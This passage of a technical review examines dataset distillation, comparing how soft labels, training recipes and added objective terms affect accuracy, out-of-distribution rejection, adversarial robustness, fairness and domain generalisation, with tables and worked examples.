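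Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, extended the comparison to three kinds of labelling. The student gets hard labels, one fixed soft label per image, or a new soft label for every augmented image. The augmentation for the last kind includes CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. The table shows their ImageNet-1K accuracies for ResNet-18, in per cent:

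| Images | Hard, IPC=10 | Hard, IPC=50 | One soft, IPC=10 | One soft, IPC=50 | Many soft, IPC=10 | Many soft, IPC=50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRe2L | 2.82 | 9.79 | 14.14 | 27.64 | 30.94 | 52.58 |
| D4M | 5.68 | 21.56 | 18.79 | 44.33 | 34.16 | 58.08 |
| Minimax | 6.32 | 19.62 | 17.97 | 40.30 | 33.88 | 57.77 |
| RDED | 14.34 | 38.49 | 19.27 | 38.78 | 32.10 | 54.42 |
| Random photographs | 5.10 | 28.52 | 19.96 | 48.49 | 28.82 | 58.10 |

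A network trained on the full dataset for the same amount of computation reached 41.86% at the smaller budget and 62.50% at the larger.

With hard labels, the choice of images matters a lot. At IPC=50, RDED beats random photographs by 10 points, while SRe2L falls almost 19 points short of them. With many soft labels, random photographs tie with the best distilled set, and even SRe2L comes within 6 points. Distilled images still help when there are very few of them. At IPC=10 with many soft labels, all four methods beat random photographs. Dey and colleagues say their finding about random photographs wouldn't extend to labelled noise.

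Soft labels also removed the advantage that MTT, one of the older matching methods, had over random photographs. On Tiny ImageNet at IPC=10, a ConvNet trained with hard labels reached 20.11% accuracy using MTT images and 6.88% using random photographs. With one soft label per image from the same teacher, the figures were 26.11% and 26.07%. The gap with hard labels shows that MTT images contain information useful for classification that random photographs lack, but the teacher's labels fully compensated for its absence.

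Dey and colleagues also tested whether the SRe2L image loss of a set of images predicts the accuracy of networks trained on it. Across 158 combinations of subset and size, they found no useful correlation after controlling for subset size. If the loss doesn't track accuracy on the known classes, minimizing it is unlikely to preserve the information needed to reject out-of-distribution inputs.

### How much of the progress comes from training the student?

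Soft labels aren't the only thing that makes distilled sets hard to compare. Papers have also trained their students differently. At IPC=10 on ImageNet-1K, published accuracies for decoupled methods ranged from 21.3% for SRe2L to 48.6% for EDC, a later method that also optimises pixels. Zhong and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 on each distilled set with one recipe, and the gap of 27.3 points shrank to 6.7:

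| Images | As published, IPC=10 | One recipe, IPC=10 | One recipe, IPC=50 | One recipe, IPC=100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRe2L | 21.3 | 40.2 | 55.2 | 59.7 |
| D4M | 27.9 | 45.4 | 60.2 | 63.5 |
| RDED | 42.0 | 46.3 | 58.9 | 61.5 |
| Minimax | 44.3 | 45.9 | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| EDC | 48.6 | 46.9 | 60.1 | 63.2 |
| Random photographs | – | 45.8 | 61.8 | 64.1 |

SRe2L gained 19 points without any change to its images. A large part of the gain came from cutting the batch size from 1,024 to 50. Training also ran longer, with a gentler learning-rate schedule and stronger augmentation. Zhong and colleagues write that random photographs with soft labels beat every decoupled method on ImageNet-1K, but their figures show this only at 50 and 100 images per class.

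Some of the remaining differences come from using real images to initialise the optimisation. EDC reaches 46.9% at IPC=10 when it starts from RDED's patches of photographs, but only 36.5% when it starts from random noise.

*DD-Ranking* (2025) partly corrects accuracy comparisons by replacing plain accuracy with two scores, one meant to remove the effect of soft labels and the other the effect of augmentation. Training recipes also affect AUROC, so two distilled sets can be compared on rejection only if their students trained in the same way.

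### What could pass through the labels?

A hard label tells the student only that a picture shows a husky. A soft label might give 70% to husky, 25% to malamute and almost nothing to teapot, which also conveys how the teacher relates the classes. How much of this the student sees depends on the temperature $T$. If a teacher's logits are 10, 2 and 0, its probabilities at $T=1$ are 99.96%, 0.03% and 0.005%, which is practically a hard label. At $T=20$, the setting Dey and colleagues used, they are 44%, 29% and 27%. When $T$ is large compared with the logits,

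$$p_c\approx\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{z_c-\bar z}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of the $K$ logits. Matching these probabilities therefore means matching how far each logit lies from the average. MSP depends only on those distances, so a student that matched its teacher perfectly on every possible input would have the teacher's MSP and the teacher's AUROC.

But the student learns to match its teacher only on its training images, which all belong to known classes. As with the two toy classifiers, models that agree on known inputs can still behave differently on outliers. A real student is more constrained than those classifiers because its architecture is similar to its teacher's and it has to reproduce many probabilities per image. It is an open question whether a few dozen images per class are enough to determine its behaviour on outliers.

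SRe2L's loss favours images that make the teacher confident, whether or not they look like photographs. Training on them could also make a student confident about unnatural images, which is the opposite of what outlier exposure does. RDED could have a similar effect because it stitches patches together and labels the result as a known class, whereas TrustDD shuffles patches and trains the network to be unsure about them. CutMix might reduce this confidence, since a mixture of a dog and a ship should get a less certain label. No published experiment tests how any of these effects changes the rejection of out-of-distribution inputs.

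*Pool-Select-Refine for Allocation-Aware Generative Dataset Distillation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses ideas from the papers that introduced MSP and popularised temperature scaling, but only to choose images. It reports no AUROC, FPR95 or calibration error for the trained networks. A diffusion model generates about twice as many candidates as the final set needs. The method discards those that the teacher assigns to another class, then favours images with high confidence and low uncertainty that differ from those already chosen. It then refines the chosen images using the teacher's soft labels. On ImageWoof at IPC=10, the method raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 34.7% to 41.2% with one of the two generators tested. Its selection rule may even make rejection worse, because it removes the ambiguous images whose labels would teach a student to make low-confidence predictions.

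### Do students inherit rejection from their teachers?

Studies of knowledge distillation have directly measured OOD detection in student models. Those students were trained on full datasets, so the results are indirect evidence about students trained on only a few images per class.

The most encouraging result is from Lee and Cheon's *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They trained teachers on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then trained students with the same architecture on the teachers' soft labels. Teachers and students had similar AUROCs. This alone proves little, because a student with the same architecture and data would probably have had a similar AUROC without a teacher.

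In a second, more informative experiment, Lee and Cheon fine-tuned teachers with outlier exposure, which improved their detection, and then trained students using only known images and the teachers' labels. The students' AUROCs followed those of the improved teachers, even though the students were trained without outliers. One teacher, exposed to Tiny ImageNet, had an AUROC of 94.19% against SVHN and 99.99% against LSUN. Its student scored 94.50% and 99.94%, and a student with a different architecture and half as many weights scored 94.19% and 99.94%. Against MNIST, both students beat the teacher, with 90.95% and 93.30% compared with 84.28%.

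If this carried over to distilled sets, it would offer an alternative to TrustDD. The distiller could train one teacher with outliers and attach its labels to images of known classes, without distilling any outliers. But Lee and Cheon's students were trained with such labels on tens of thousands of real images, and a set of 100 images may convey far less.

In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, Abbasi (2026) used a stricter control and found less of an effect. The classifiers had to identify which of 102 web services produced a stream of encrypted traffic, and flag traffic from services they had never seen. Abbasi trained two teachers with nearly equal accuracy but different designs, then used each to train a separate copy of the same small student. If a student's scores on unknown traffic moved towards its own teacher's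 scores but not the other teacher's, its own teacher's labels had to be the cause.

The scores did move in this way at $T=4$, but not at $T=1$, where the labels were almost one-hot. The labels transferred the teacher's particular pattern of scores, but the students were no better at detecting unknown traffic with MSP or energy than a student trained on hard labels. In another test, a teacher became overconfident by relying on a misleading feature and passed its overconfidence to a student that never saw the feature, though that student's detection still improved slightly.

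The results depended on the choice of score. With a feature-based detector, the large teacher's AUROC was 7.3 points higher than that of the student trained on hard labels, and training the student at $T=4$ closed most of that gap. Label smoothing, which needs no teacher, improved AUROC even more than training at $T=4$. Abbasi added this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than the pre-registered tests. It also conflicts with Lee and Cheon, who found that label smoothing always reduced AUROC on images. The two studies used different data and scores, and neither used a distilled dataset.

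Inheritance has some further support for MSP on images. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* reports that MSP worked better on the students it tested than on ordinary networks of the same design.

How the teacher's knowledge reaches the student also seems to matter. In *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models to classify banking questions and used other collections of user requests as outliers. Their method makes the teacher less certain on difficult examples and shifts some probability away from its confident mistakes. Against outliers from CLINC150, a set of requests covering 150 purposes, their student had an AUROC of 94.52% and an FPR95 of 24.24%. Students from three other distillation methods had AUROCs between 79.06% and 93.91%, and FPR95s between 30.08% and 70.04%. The comparison includes neither the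 teacher nor a student trained without one, so it can't show that the student inherited its ability to reject outliers. Some of the other methods also match internal features, so the labels aren't the only difference.

Averaging the predictions of several teachers may lose information that is useful for OOD detection. EDC and some other decoupled methods combine the probabilities of several networks into one label. If one teacher gives a class 90% and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, the same as if both had given it 50%. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) trained a student to reproduce the spread of an ensemble's predictions as well as their average. The student generally matched the ensemble's OOD detection, and the paper concludes that information about disagreement within the ensemble is important for this. A distilled set could keep this information by storing each teacher's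 label separately, though this would take even more space.

### Separating the labels from the images

A fairly small experiment on CIFAR-10 could show whether labels or images determine rejection. It would use two sets of 100 images, one distilled with DSA and one chosen at random from the real photographs. Each set would get four kinds of label:

- hard labels
- smoothed hard labels
- soft labels from an ordinary teacher
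- soft labels from a teacher trained with outlier exposure

The two teachers should have nearly the same accuracy, and the temperature should be at least 4 so that the labels stay soft. All eight combinations would use the same student architecture, augmentation, batch size and number of training steps. Each would need several runs, with AUROC and FPR95 measured on real outlier datasets, including CIFAR-100 as a near-OOD test.

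Comparing the two sets of images under hard labels would supply the random-photograph baseline missing from the TrustDD study. When a teacher provides soft labels, the images mostly don't matter for accuracy, and repeating the comparison with those labels would show whether they matter for rejection.

Comparing soft labels with hard ones isn't enough to show that students inherit a teacher's ability to reject outliers, because soft labels also raise accuracy. Zhong and colleagues found that they raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on 100 random CIFAR-10 photographs from 23.5% to 42.3%, and AUROC might rise for that reason alone. Smoothed labels would show how much of the gain comes from softening itself, but the comparison between the two teachers is the most useful. Outlier exposure raised the full-data ConvNet's AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 13 points. If students trained on the same 100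 images differed by close to that much, depending only on which teacher labelled them, then the ability to reject outliers can pass through the labels. If they barely differed, 100 images would be too few to transfer it, and distilling outliers would remain the better-supported approach.

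## Do other safety-relevant properties survive distillation?

One explanation for the loss of rejection is that the ordinary distillation objective has no term for it. If so, other properties that the objective leaves out should also deteriorate, and should improve when researchers add them. Studies of adversarial robustness, fairness between groups and accuracy under changed conditions partly test this. Adding a property to the objective usually improved it. It is much less clear that ordinary distillation had damaged these properties, and in several experiments models trained on the distilled set did better than models trained on the full data.

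### Adversarial robustness

An adversarial attack makes a network misclassify an image by changing its pixels, usually too little for a person to notice. A budget of 2/255 lets the attack change each colour value by at most two of the 255 steps in its range. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that raises the network's loss while staying within the budget. Robust accuracy is accuracy on the attacked images.

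In *DD-RobustBench*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2024) attacked networks trained on sets from nine distillation methods, none of which optimised for robustness. They found that networks trained on distilled sets were generally more robust than those trained on the original data, and that smaller distilled sets often gave more robust networks than larger ones. For example, when DC sets for CIFAR-10 grew from one image per class to fifty, accuracy on clean images rose from 30% to 55%, but accuracy under one of the attacks fell from 18% to 14%.

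Some of this advantage depends on the measure. A common one is the drop rate, the share of clean accuracy that an attack removes. With one SRe2L image per class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 13.49% to 7.17% under PGD, a drop of 47%. With fifty images per class, it fell from 63.28% to 16.12%, a drop of 75%. By this measure the smaller set is more robust, but the network trained on it was barely better than guessing on clean images, and the network trained on the larger set classified more than twice as many attacked images correctly.

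*BEARD* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) also found higher robustness ratios for distilled sets than for full-size training. The ratio uses an attack success rate, which is the share of all images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. If a network has 40% accuracy and the attack succeeds on every image it had classified correctly, the success rate is 40% and no accuracy remains. If a network has 90% accuracy and the attack succeeds on half of those images, the success rate is 45%, so the network looks less robust even though it keeps 45% accuracy under attack. Successful attacks also took longer to find against networks trained on the full data, which counts in those networks' favour.

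Models trained on some distilled sets are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization* (AAAI 2025), Xue, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on an SRe2L set for ImageNette at IPC=10. Its accuracy was 42.42% on clean images and 4.76% under a PGD attack with a budget of only 1/255. They first tried the usual defence, adversarial training, which attacks the training images while the network learns. Distilling from a teacher trained this way raised robust accuracy to 9.93%, but clean accuracy fell to 12.81%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

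Their own method, GUARD, instead makes the teacher's loss less curved around each real image. If an attacker can move an image $x$ by a vector $v$ of length at most $\rho$, a second-order approximation to the loss $\ell$ gives

$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\rho}\ell(x+v)\;\lesssim\;\ell(x)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell(x)\rVert+\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_1(x)$$

The gradient is with respect to the pixels, and $\lambda_1$ is the largest curvature in any direction. Suppose two networks both have a loss of 0.2 and a slope of 0.5 at some image, with $\rho=0.2$. The attacked loss is at most 0.32 if the curvature is 1, and at most 0.70 if it is 20.

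Calculating $\lambda_1$ exactly is expensive, so GUARD estimates the curvature by comparing two gradients:

$$\ell_{\text{GUARD}}(x)=\ell(x)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla\ell(x+hu)-\nabla\ell(x)\rVert^2,\qquad u=\frac{\nabla\ell(x)}{\lVert\nabla\ell(x)\rVert}$$

It takes a step of length $h$ in the direction $u$, in which the loss rises fastest, and computes the gradient again. If the loss is linear, the gradients match and the penalty is zero. Xue and colleagues omit a separate penalty on the slope because they assume the loss is convex in the pixels, which is doubtful for a neural network. But they also tested a slope penalty alone, and it worked less well, with robust accuracies of 14% to 17% on ImageNette at IPC=10.

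GUARD raised robust accuracy there from 4.76% to 23.87% and clean accuracy from 42.42% to 57.93%. On ImageNet-1K at IPC=50, robust accuracy rose from 0.59% to 9.77%, but clean accuracy fell from 46.80% to 39.89%. GUARD applies its penalty only when training the teacher, which in SRe2L shapes the images and then supplies soft labels. The student's robustness may therefore come from the labels, and the study doesn't separate their effect from that of the images.

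In a counter-example from the same study, an ordinary MTT set for ImageNette at IPC=10 gave 39.85% accuracy under PGD, far above GUARD's 23.87%, with almost equal clean accuracy. GUARD matched MTT under PGD at IPC=50 and beat it at IPC=100. Xue and colleagues nevertheless write that GUARD consistently beats MTT. They trained a ConvNet on the MTT set and a ResNet-18 on GUARD's, so the architecture may explain MTT's lead at IPC=10.

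### Do averages hide the images that matter?

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, an ICML paper, argue that earlier methods spend too much effort on images that are already safe. They define an image's robust margin as the smallest lead that an attacker can leave the correct class:

$$m(x)=\min_{\lVert v\rVert\le\varepsilon}\Big[z_y(x+v)-\max_{k\ne y}z_k(x+v)\Big]$$

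where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. The network withstands every allowed attack on $x$ if $m(x)$ is positive.

Suppose 95 of 100 images have a margin of 4 and the other five have a margin of −0.2. The average margin is 3.79 and the robust error is 5%. Raising the 95 positive margins to 5 lifts the average to 4.74 but prevents no errors. Raising the other five to 0.1 instead lifts the average only to 3.805 but eliminates all the errors. An objective that averages over images can therefore improve a lot without making the network more robust.

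Li and colleagues overstate the case when they say that the smallest margin governs robust error, because robust error counts the images with margins of zero or less. Raising the worst margin from −5 to −4 doesn't change that count, but raising another image's margin from −0.1 to 0.1 lowers it by one. Images with margins close to zero may therefore deserve more attention than those with the worst margins.

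C2R attacks the synthetic images during distillation, estimates each image's margin and processes the images with the smallest margins first. It also adds a contrastive loss that moves an image's features towards those of its attacked version and of other images in its class, and away from those of other classes. ROME, an earlier robust method, matches only the class averages of clean and attacked features.

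On CIFAR-10 at IPC=10, robust accuracy averaged over the attacks was 24.81% with neither component, 26.73% with the ordering alone, 26.04% with the contrastive loss alone and 28.41% with both. The ordering improved robustness both with and without the contrastive loss, which gives some support to the argument about averages.

Li and colleagues report that C2R's robust accuracy is 2.8% higher on average than that of earlier robust distillation methods across datasets and attacks. This comparison is loose because ROME is the only baseline designed for robustness, and the only ImageNet baseline is ordinary MTT. On CIFAR-10 at IPC=10, C2R reached 29.12% under PGD compared with ROME's 24.01%, with similar clean accuracy. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, whose protocol C2R follows, an ordinary MTT set gave about 22% under PGD but 61% on clean images, compared with C2R's 48%, so greater robustness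 still comes with a considerable loss of clean accuracy.

### Fairness across groups

A classifier can have good overall accuracy while failing on one group of people or one kind of image. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* measures this with the equalized-odds difference:

$$\text{EOD}=\max_{y,a,b}\Big|P(\hat y=y\mid y,a)-P(\hat y=y\mid y,b)\Big|$$

For each class $y$, the measure compares how often the network recognises members of groups $a$ and $b$, and its value is the largest gap. If a network recognises 90% of colour photographs of ships but 40% of greyscale ones, the gap for ships is 50 percentage points.

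Ordinary matching can widen such gaps because it uses one average per class as its target. Suppose a feature averages 0 in a group with 90% of a class's images and 10 in a group with the rest. The class average is 1, which is 1 unit from the majority's average and 9 from the minority's. The paper's method, COBRA, weights the groups equally, so the target is 5, which is equally far from both. COBRA needs group labels during distillation.

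The table shows EOD and accuracy for distribution matching (DM) with and without COBRA. CIFAR10-S links class to whether a photograph is in colour, and Coloured MNIST links each digit to a colour. UTKFace and BFFHQ contain photographs of faces.

| Dataset | IPC | EOD, full data | EOD, DM | EOD, COBRA | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, DM | Accuracy, COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-S | 100 | 48.96 | 82.87 | 9.37 | 69.7 | 45.4 | 62.4 |
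| Coloured MNIST | 50 | 10.06 | 100.0 | 8.10 | 97.7 | 59.6 | 96.9 |
| UTKFace | 50 | 43.60 | 53.50 | 35.00 | 83.3 | 72.3 | 74.8 |
| BFFHQ | 10 | 64.00 | 44.80 | 15.73 | 72.7 | 65.1 | 69.5 |

On Coloured MNIST, the network trained on distilled data had an EOD of 100, meaning that it always recognised some digit in one colour and never in another. The full-data network had an EOD of only 10. COBRA removed nearly all of the added bias and restored the accuracy. Its gains on CIFAR10-S also carried over to AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-18 at IPC=50, where EOD fell from 62–74 to 10–16.

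In a controlled experiment on CIFAR10-S with 50 images per class, raising the majority group's share from 60% to 85% increased EOD from 14.13 to 52.60 with the full data, from 27.05 to 78.54 with DM, and from 8.53 to only 13.27 with COBRA. The full-data network had no fairness correction, so COBRA's lower figures don't show that distilled data are inherently fairer. A full-data network that also weighted the groups equally would be a better comparison.

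On BFFHQ, ordinary distilled sets had a smaller gap than the full data in 11 of 12 combinations of method and size, which contradicts the paper's general claim that distillation amplifies bias. Networks trained on them were also less accurate, at 51% to 66%, compared with 73% for the full data. The smallest gap, 7.12, came with an accuracy of 51.1% on a two-class task, which is close to guessing, and a network that is nearly guessing performs about equally badly on both groups.

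The same problem affects one of COBRA's results. COBRA combined with MTT cut EOD from 32.96 to 9.12 on BFFHQ at IPC=10, but accuracy fell from 61.64% to 51.86%. Most of COBRA's other improvements can't be explained this way, because accuracy rose as the gap shrank.

### Accuracy under changed conditions

A network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons of dogs should also label a sketch of one as a dog, so testing it on sketches measures OOD generalisation, not detection. *Spectral Gradient Surgery for Domain-Generalizable Dataset Distillation* introduces Domain Generalizable Dataset Distillation, which aims to produce distilled sets that still work in a new visual style, or domain.

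One experiment used four digit datasets, including MNIST and SVHN. It distilled three of them together, tested on the fourth, and repeated this with each dataset held out in turn. Average accuracy on the held-out dataset was 83.1% with the full data, 65.1% with ordinary DM at IPC=10, and 36.3% with the same number of randomly selected images.

Distillation usually lowers accuracy even on familiar data, which explains part of this loss. The DM networks reached 79.1% on the familiar collections, but the paper gives no matching full-data figure. If the full-data network scored 100% there, the DM networks would retain 77% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 75% on the unseen collection. If it scored a more realistic 95%, they would retain 81%. Distillation therefore probably harms accuracy slightly more under changed conditions.

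The proposed method, Spectral Gradient Surgery (SGS), looks for changes to a synthetic image that would help in every domain. It computes the DM gradient separately for each domain and splits it into spatial frequencies, which correspond to coarse and fine patterns. For each frequency, it measures agreement between the domains:

$$r=\frac{\big|\sum_s G^s\big|}{\sum_s |G^s|}$$

where $G^s$ is the gradient component from domain $s$. Two domains with components of 1 and 1 give $r=1$, while components of 1 and −1 cancel and give $r=0$. SGS adds an update that favours high-agreement components. A second update pulls each image towards one assigned domain, to keep the set varied.

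SGS raised accuracy on the unseen digit collection from 65.1% to 67.7% and left accuracy on the familiar collections almost unchanged, at 78.9%. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it raised unseen-domain accuracy from 35.6% to 38.6%, while training on the full data gave 49.7%. These gains are modest, and the paper tested SGS only with distribution matching.

*Group Distributionally Robust Dataset Distillation with Risk Minimization* (2024) also reports gains from adding robustness to the objective, with accuracy rising from 46.7% to 50.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.9% to 55.2% on ImageNet-10.

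Ordinary distillation did well when MNIST was the only source. A network trained on all the MNIST images averaged 45.3% on the other three digit collections, and one trained on 100 images distilled with DM averaged 42.6%. However, a network trained on 100 random MNIST images averaged 38.1%, only 7.2 points below the full dataset, so cutting the dataset to 100 images did little harm even without distillation. Training on plain black-and-white digits apparently does little to help a network recognize house numbers, even with many images.

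### How far does the pattern hold?

The idea that distillation keeps only what its objective measures is too simple. Many of the exceptions involve measures on which a weak classifier can score well. An extreme case is a classifier that gives every image the same class probabilities:

| Property | Measure | Score of the constant classifier | Ordinary distillation compared with full data |
|---|---|---|---|
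| Rejection | AUROC | 50%, the chance level | Worse on all seven datasets |
| Changed conditions | Accuracy in a new domain | Chance level | Usually worse, but only slightly for MNIST alone |
| Fairness | EOD | 0, a perfect score | Often worse, but usually better on BFFHQ |
| Adversarial robustness | Drop rate | 0, a perfect score | Often better |
| Calibration | ECE | 0 if its confidence equals its accuracy | Better or worse, depending on the method |

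Distillation makes classifiers less accurate, which tends to lower AUROC but can make a drop rate or fairness gap look better. The comparison therefore can't show whether rejection declines because the distillation objective omits it or because accuracy falls. The measure doesn't explain every exception, since the DC sets lost robust accuracy as they grew even though clean accuracy rose. The amplified bias on Coloured MNIST is stronger evidence for the original idea, because the full-data network had a small fairness gap and a simple change to the distillation target nearly restored that small gap.

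There is more consistent evidence that adding a property to the distillation objective improves that property. The gains from distilling outliers are one example. As with pseudo-outliers, such improvements don't prove that distillation caused the problem, because the same change may help networks trained on the full dataset even more, as Zhou and colleagues found for adversarial training.

None of these improvements can replace a test of whether a model rejects outliers. When an attacker can move each known input by up to 0.1, the two toy classifiers from earlier both have a smallest robust margin of 2.7 and resist every attack, yet their AUROCs on outliers near $x=10$ are 0% and 100%. Good accuracy on known classes doesn't guarantee safe behaviour either. *InkDrop* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that distilled sets can carry deliberately planted misbehaviour that ordinary accuracy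 tests miss.

Rejection may also be harder to add to the objective, because a term for it needs outliers as well as images of known classes. GUARD, C2R, COBRA and SGS compute their extra terms from images of known classes, sometimes with group or domain labels.

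## What would a trustworthy distillation objective have to measure?

TrustDD does include outliers in its objective, and its starting point is close to what a user would want. Ma and colleagues begin with a combined risk that adds up the three mistakes a classifier with a rejection threshold can make:

$$\mathcal{R}=P_{\text{in}}\big(\arg\max f(x)\ne y\big)+\lambda\,P_{\text{in}}\big(S(x)<\delta\big)+\lambda\,P_{\text{out}}\big(S(x')>\delta\big)$$

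The first term is the share of known inputs that the classifier mislabels, the second is the share of known inputs that it rejects, and the third is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. $S$ is the detection score, $\delta$ the threshold and $\lambda$ the weight on rejection. With $\lambda=0.5$, a classifier that mislabels 20% of known inputs, rejects 5% of them and accepts 40% of OOD inputs has a risk of 0.20 + 0.025 + 0.20, or 0.425.

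### From the risk to the loss

Gradient descent can't lower this risk directly, because each term counts errors and a tiny change to a pixel usually changes no count. TrustDD therefore trains on its smooth two-term loss, whose outlier term rewards near-uniform probabilities. This loss contains neither $S$ nor $\delta$ and has no separate term for known images that the system wrongly rejects.

The loss and the risk can therefore rank outliers differently. Suppose a ten-class network receives two outliers. For the first, it assigns 55% probability to one class and 5% to each of the others. For the second, it assigns 19.98% to each of five classes and 0.02% to each of the other five. The outlier loss is 2.76 for the first and 5.06 for the second, so it penalizes the second more. But with an MSP threshold of 50%, the system accepts the first, which scores 55%, and rejects the second, which scores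 about 20%.

The risk counts two errors for a known image that the classifier both mislabels and rejects, although rejecting such an image is usually the best available outcome. This matters for distilled sets because a network with 52% accuracy mislabels almost half of all known images. A better first term would be the share of known images that the system accepts and then mislabels. *OpenworldAUC* (2025) points out a similar problem with AUROC, which ignores whether accepted inputs get the right label.

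### Getting the order right

AUROC is the share of correctly ordered pairs, so a loss defined on pairs is a natural replacement for the outlier term. He, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Molecular Foundation Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a small detector this way on top of a frozen network for molecules. With the sign changed so that a high score means a familiar input, their loss is

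$$L_{\text{pair}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-\beta(S(x)-S(x'))}\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a known input, $x'$ an outlier, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to small differences. At $\beta=1$, a pair costs 0.13 if the known input scores 2 higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. He and colleagues report an average AUROC gain of 28.3% over five molecular datasets. Their benchmarks supplied OOD molecules for training as well as testing, so the test may have been easier than one with an entirely new kind of outlier.

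Comparing pairs takes little computation. A batch of 128 known images and 128 outliers needs only 256 passes through the network and gives 16,384 pairs. Optimisation is harder. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, found that pairwise training can stall while many pairs are still badly misordered. When the average gradient does little to correct those pairs, progress depends on the noise from small batches. With batches of $B$ known inputs and $B$ outliers, the variance of this noise normally shrinks as $1/B$, but in some regions the useful part shrinks as $1/B^2$. In their one-dimensional simulation, 76% of runs escaped such a region with ordinary noise, compared with 3% with the weaker noise.

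They recommend a squared hinge loss, $\max(0,\,m-(S(x)-S(x')))^2$. With a margin $m$ of 1, its gradient has size 6 for a pair misordered by 2, 22 for a pair misordered by 10, and zero for a pair correctly ordered by more than 1. The logistic loss above gives the two misordered pairs nearly equal gradients, of size 0.88 and 1.00.

Warming up the detector with ordinary cross-entropy, which trains it to label each input as known or unknown, can also help. If the average losses on the two groups add up to $R$, then at most $R/\ln(1+e^{M/2})$ of the pairs of known and unknown inputs are misordered by $M$ or more. With $R=0.2$ and $M=4$, the limit is about 9%. Distillation keeps restarting from random weights, so it would probably need a warm-up after every restart.

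### Fixing the level

Adding 5 to every score leaves the pairwise loss unchanged. A network trained with this loss can therefore learn to rank inputs without giving the recipient of a distilled set any indication of where to put the threshold. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained energy scores with a single margin on the difference between known inputs and outliers. The difference stabilized, but the scores kept drifting.

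Their published solution sets a separate target for each group. With the sign flipped as before,

$$L_{\text{margin}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{in}}-S(x))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\max(0,\,S(x')-m_{\text{out}})^2\big]$$

Suppose $m_{\text{in}}=23$ and $m_{\text{out}}=5$. A known image that scores 20 has a loss of 9, as does an outlier that scores 8. If training met both targets, any threshold between 5 and 23 would separate known images from outliers. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on the full data, fine-tuning with this loss gave an average FPR95 of 3.32%, compared with 8.53% for outlier exposure.

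This adds two more settings to tune for each dataset, and perhaps for each architecture. Liu and colleagues chose their values by FPR95 on a validation set. The search ranges in their paper seem to be swapped, because as printed they would allow known images and outliers to have the same range of scores without penalty.

Matching the full-data model's scores would avoid the margins. This term, and those that follow, are proposals for this reference, with no experiments behind them. The distiller would pass the same $n$ held-out images through a full-data network and a network trained on the distilled set, sort each network's scores, and average the gaps between scores of equal rank:

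$$L_{\text{match}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|S_{(i)}(\theta^{\mathcal{S}})-S_{(i)}(\theta^{\mathcal{T}})\big|$$

If the full-data scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and the distilled ones are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the loss is 0.17. The calculation would cover known images and each kind of outlier separately. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on these distributions, so if the loss were zero for every group, both measures and the right threshold would match those of the full-data model.

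The distiller would have to train a full-data network for every architecture, and the target would be only as good as that network. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary full-data ConvNet accepted 77% of outliers, while the one trained with real outliers accepted 35%, making it a much better target. The margin term and the matching term both fix the level of the scores, so one of them should be enough.

### Averages and worst cases

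Ordinary distillation already averages over random starting weights. Averaging over architectures as well would stop the distilled set from depending on the quirks of one ConvNet. Using four networks of similar size would take about four times as much computation as using one, and the averaging could lower accuracy on the original ConvNet. It might not help the other architectures much either, since a ResNet learned better from images distilled through a ConvNet than from images distilled through a ResNet.

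Averaging over different families of outlier is riskier, because good results on some families can hide a failure on another. Here are invented AUROC figures for two distilled sets:

| Outlier family | Full data | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 80 | 72 | 84 |
| Scenes | 80 | 72 | 84 |
| Unfamiliar animals | 80 | 72 | 82 |
| Noise | 80 | 72 | 38 |
| Mean | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Largest loss from full data | – | 8 | 42 |

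Set A is somewhat worse than the full data on every outlier family. Set B is better on three families, but on noise it is worse than random guessing. The two sets have the same mean AUROC, and pooling the outliers doesn't separate them, because AUROC on an equal mixture of families is the mean of their separate AUROCs. Pooled FPR95 is also an average over families once the threshold is set. If Set B were one point more accurate on the known classes, an objective that combined accuracy with mean AUROC would favor it. An objective based on the largest loss in AUROC on any one family would favor Set A.

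The DSA and TESLA sets for CIFAR-10 are close to a real example. Their AUROCs differ by less than 1.5 points on each of the five photograph collections, but only the TESLA set fails on noise. Li and colleagues made a related argument for C2R, where averaging over images hid the ones an attack could flip.

The objective should also take the worst case over detection scores if the recipient can choose which one to use. If the distiller publishes a recommended score, this is unnecessary and would only make the problem harder.

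The worst of several measured losses is noisier than their average. Five families and three scores give 15 measured losses. If each had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the largest would average about 2.6 points even if distillation had done no harm. Errors on the same network tend to be correlated, so the largest would be smaller in practice, but the permitted loss still shouldn't be much below 2.6 points.

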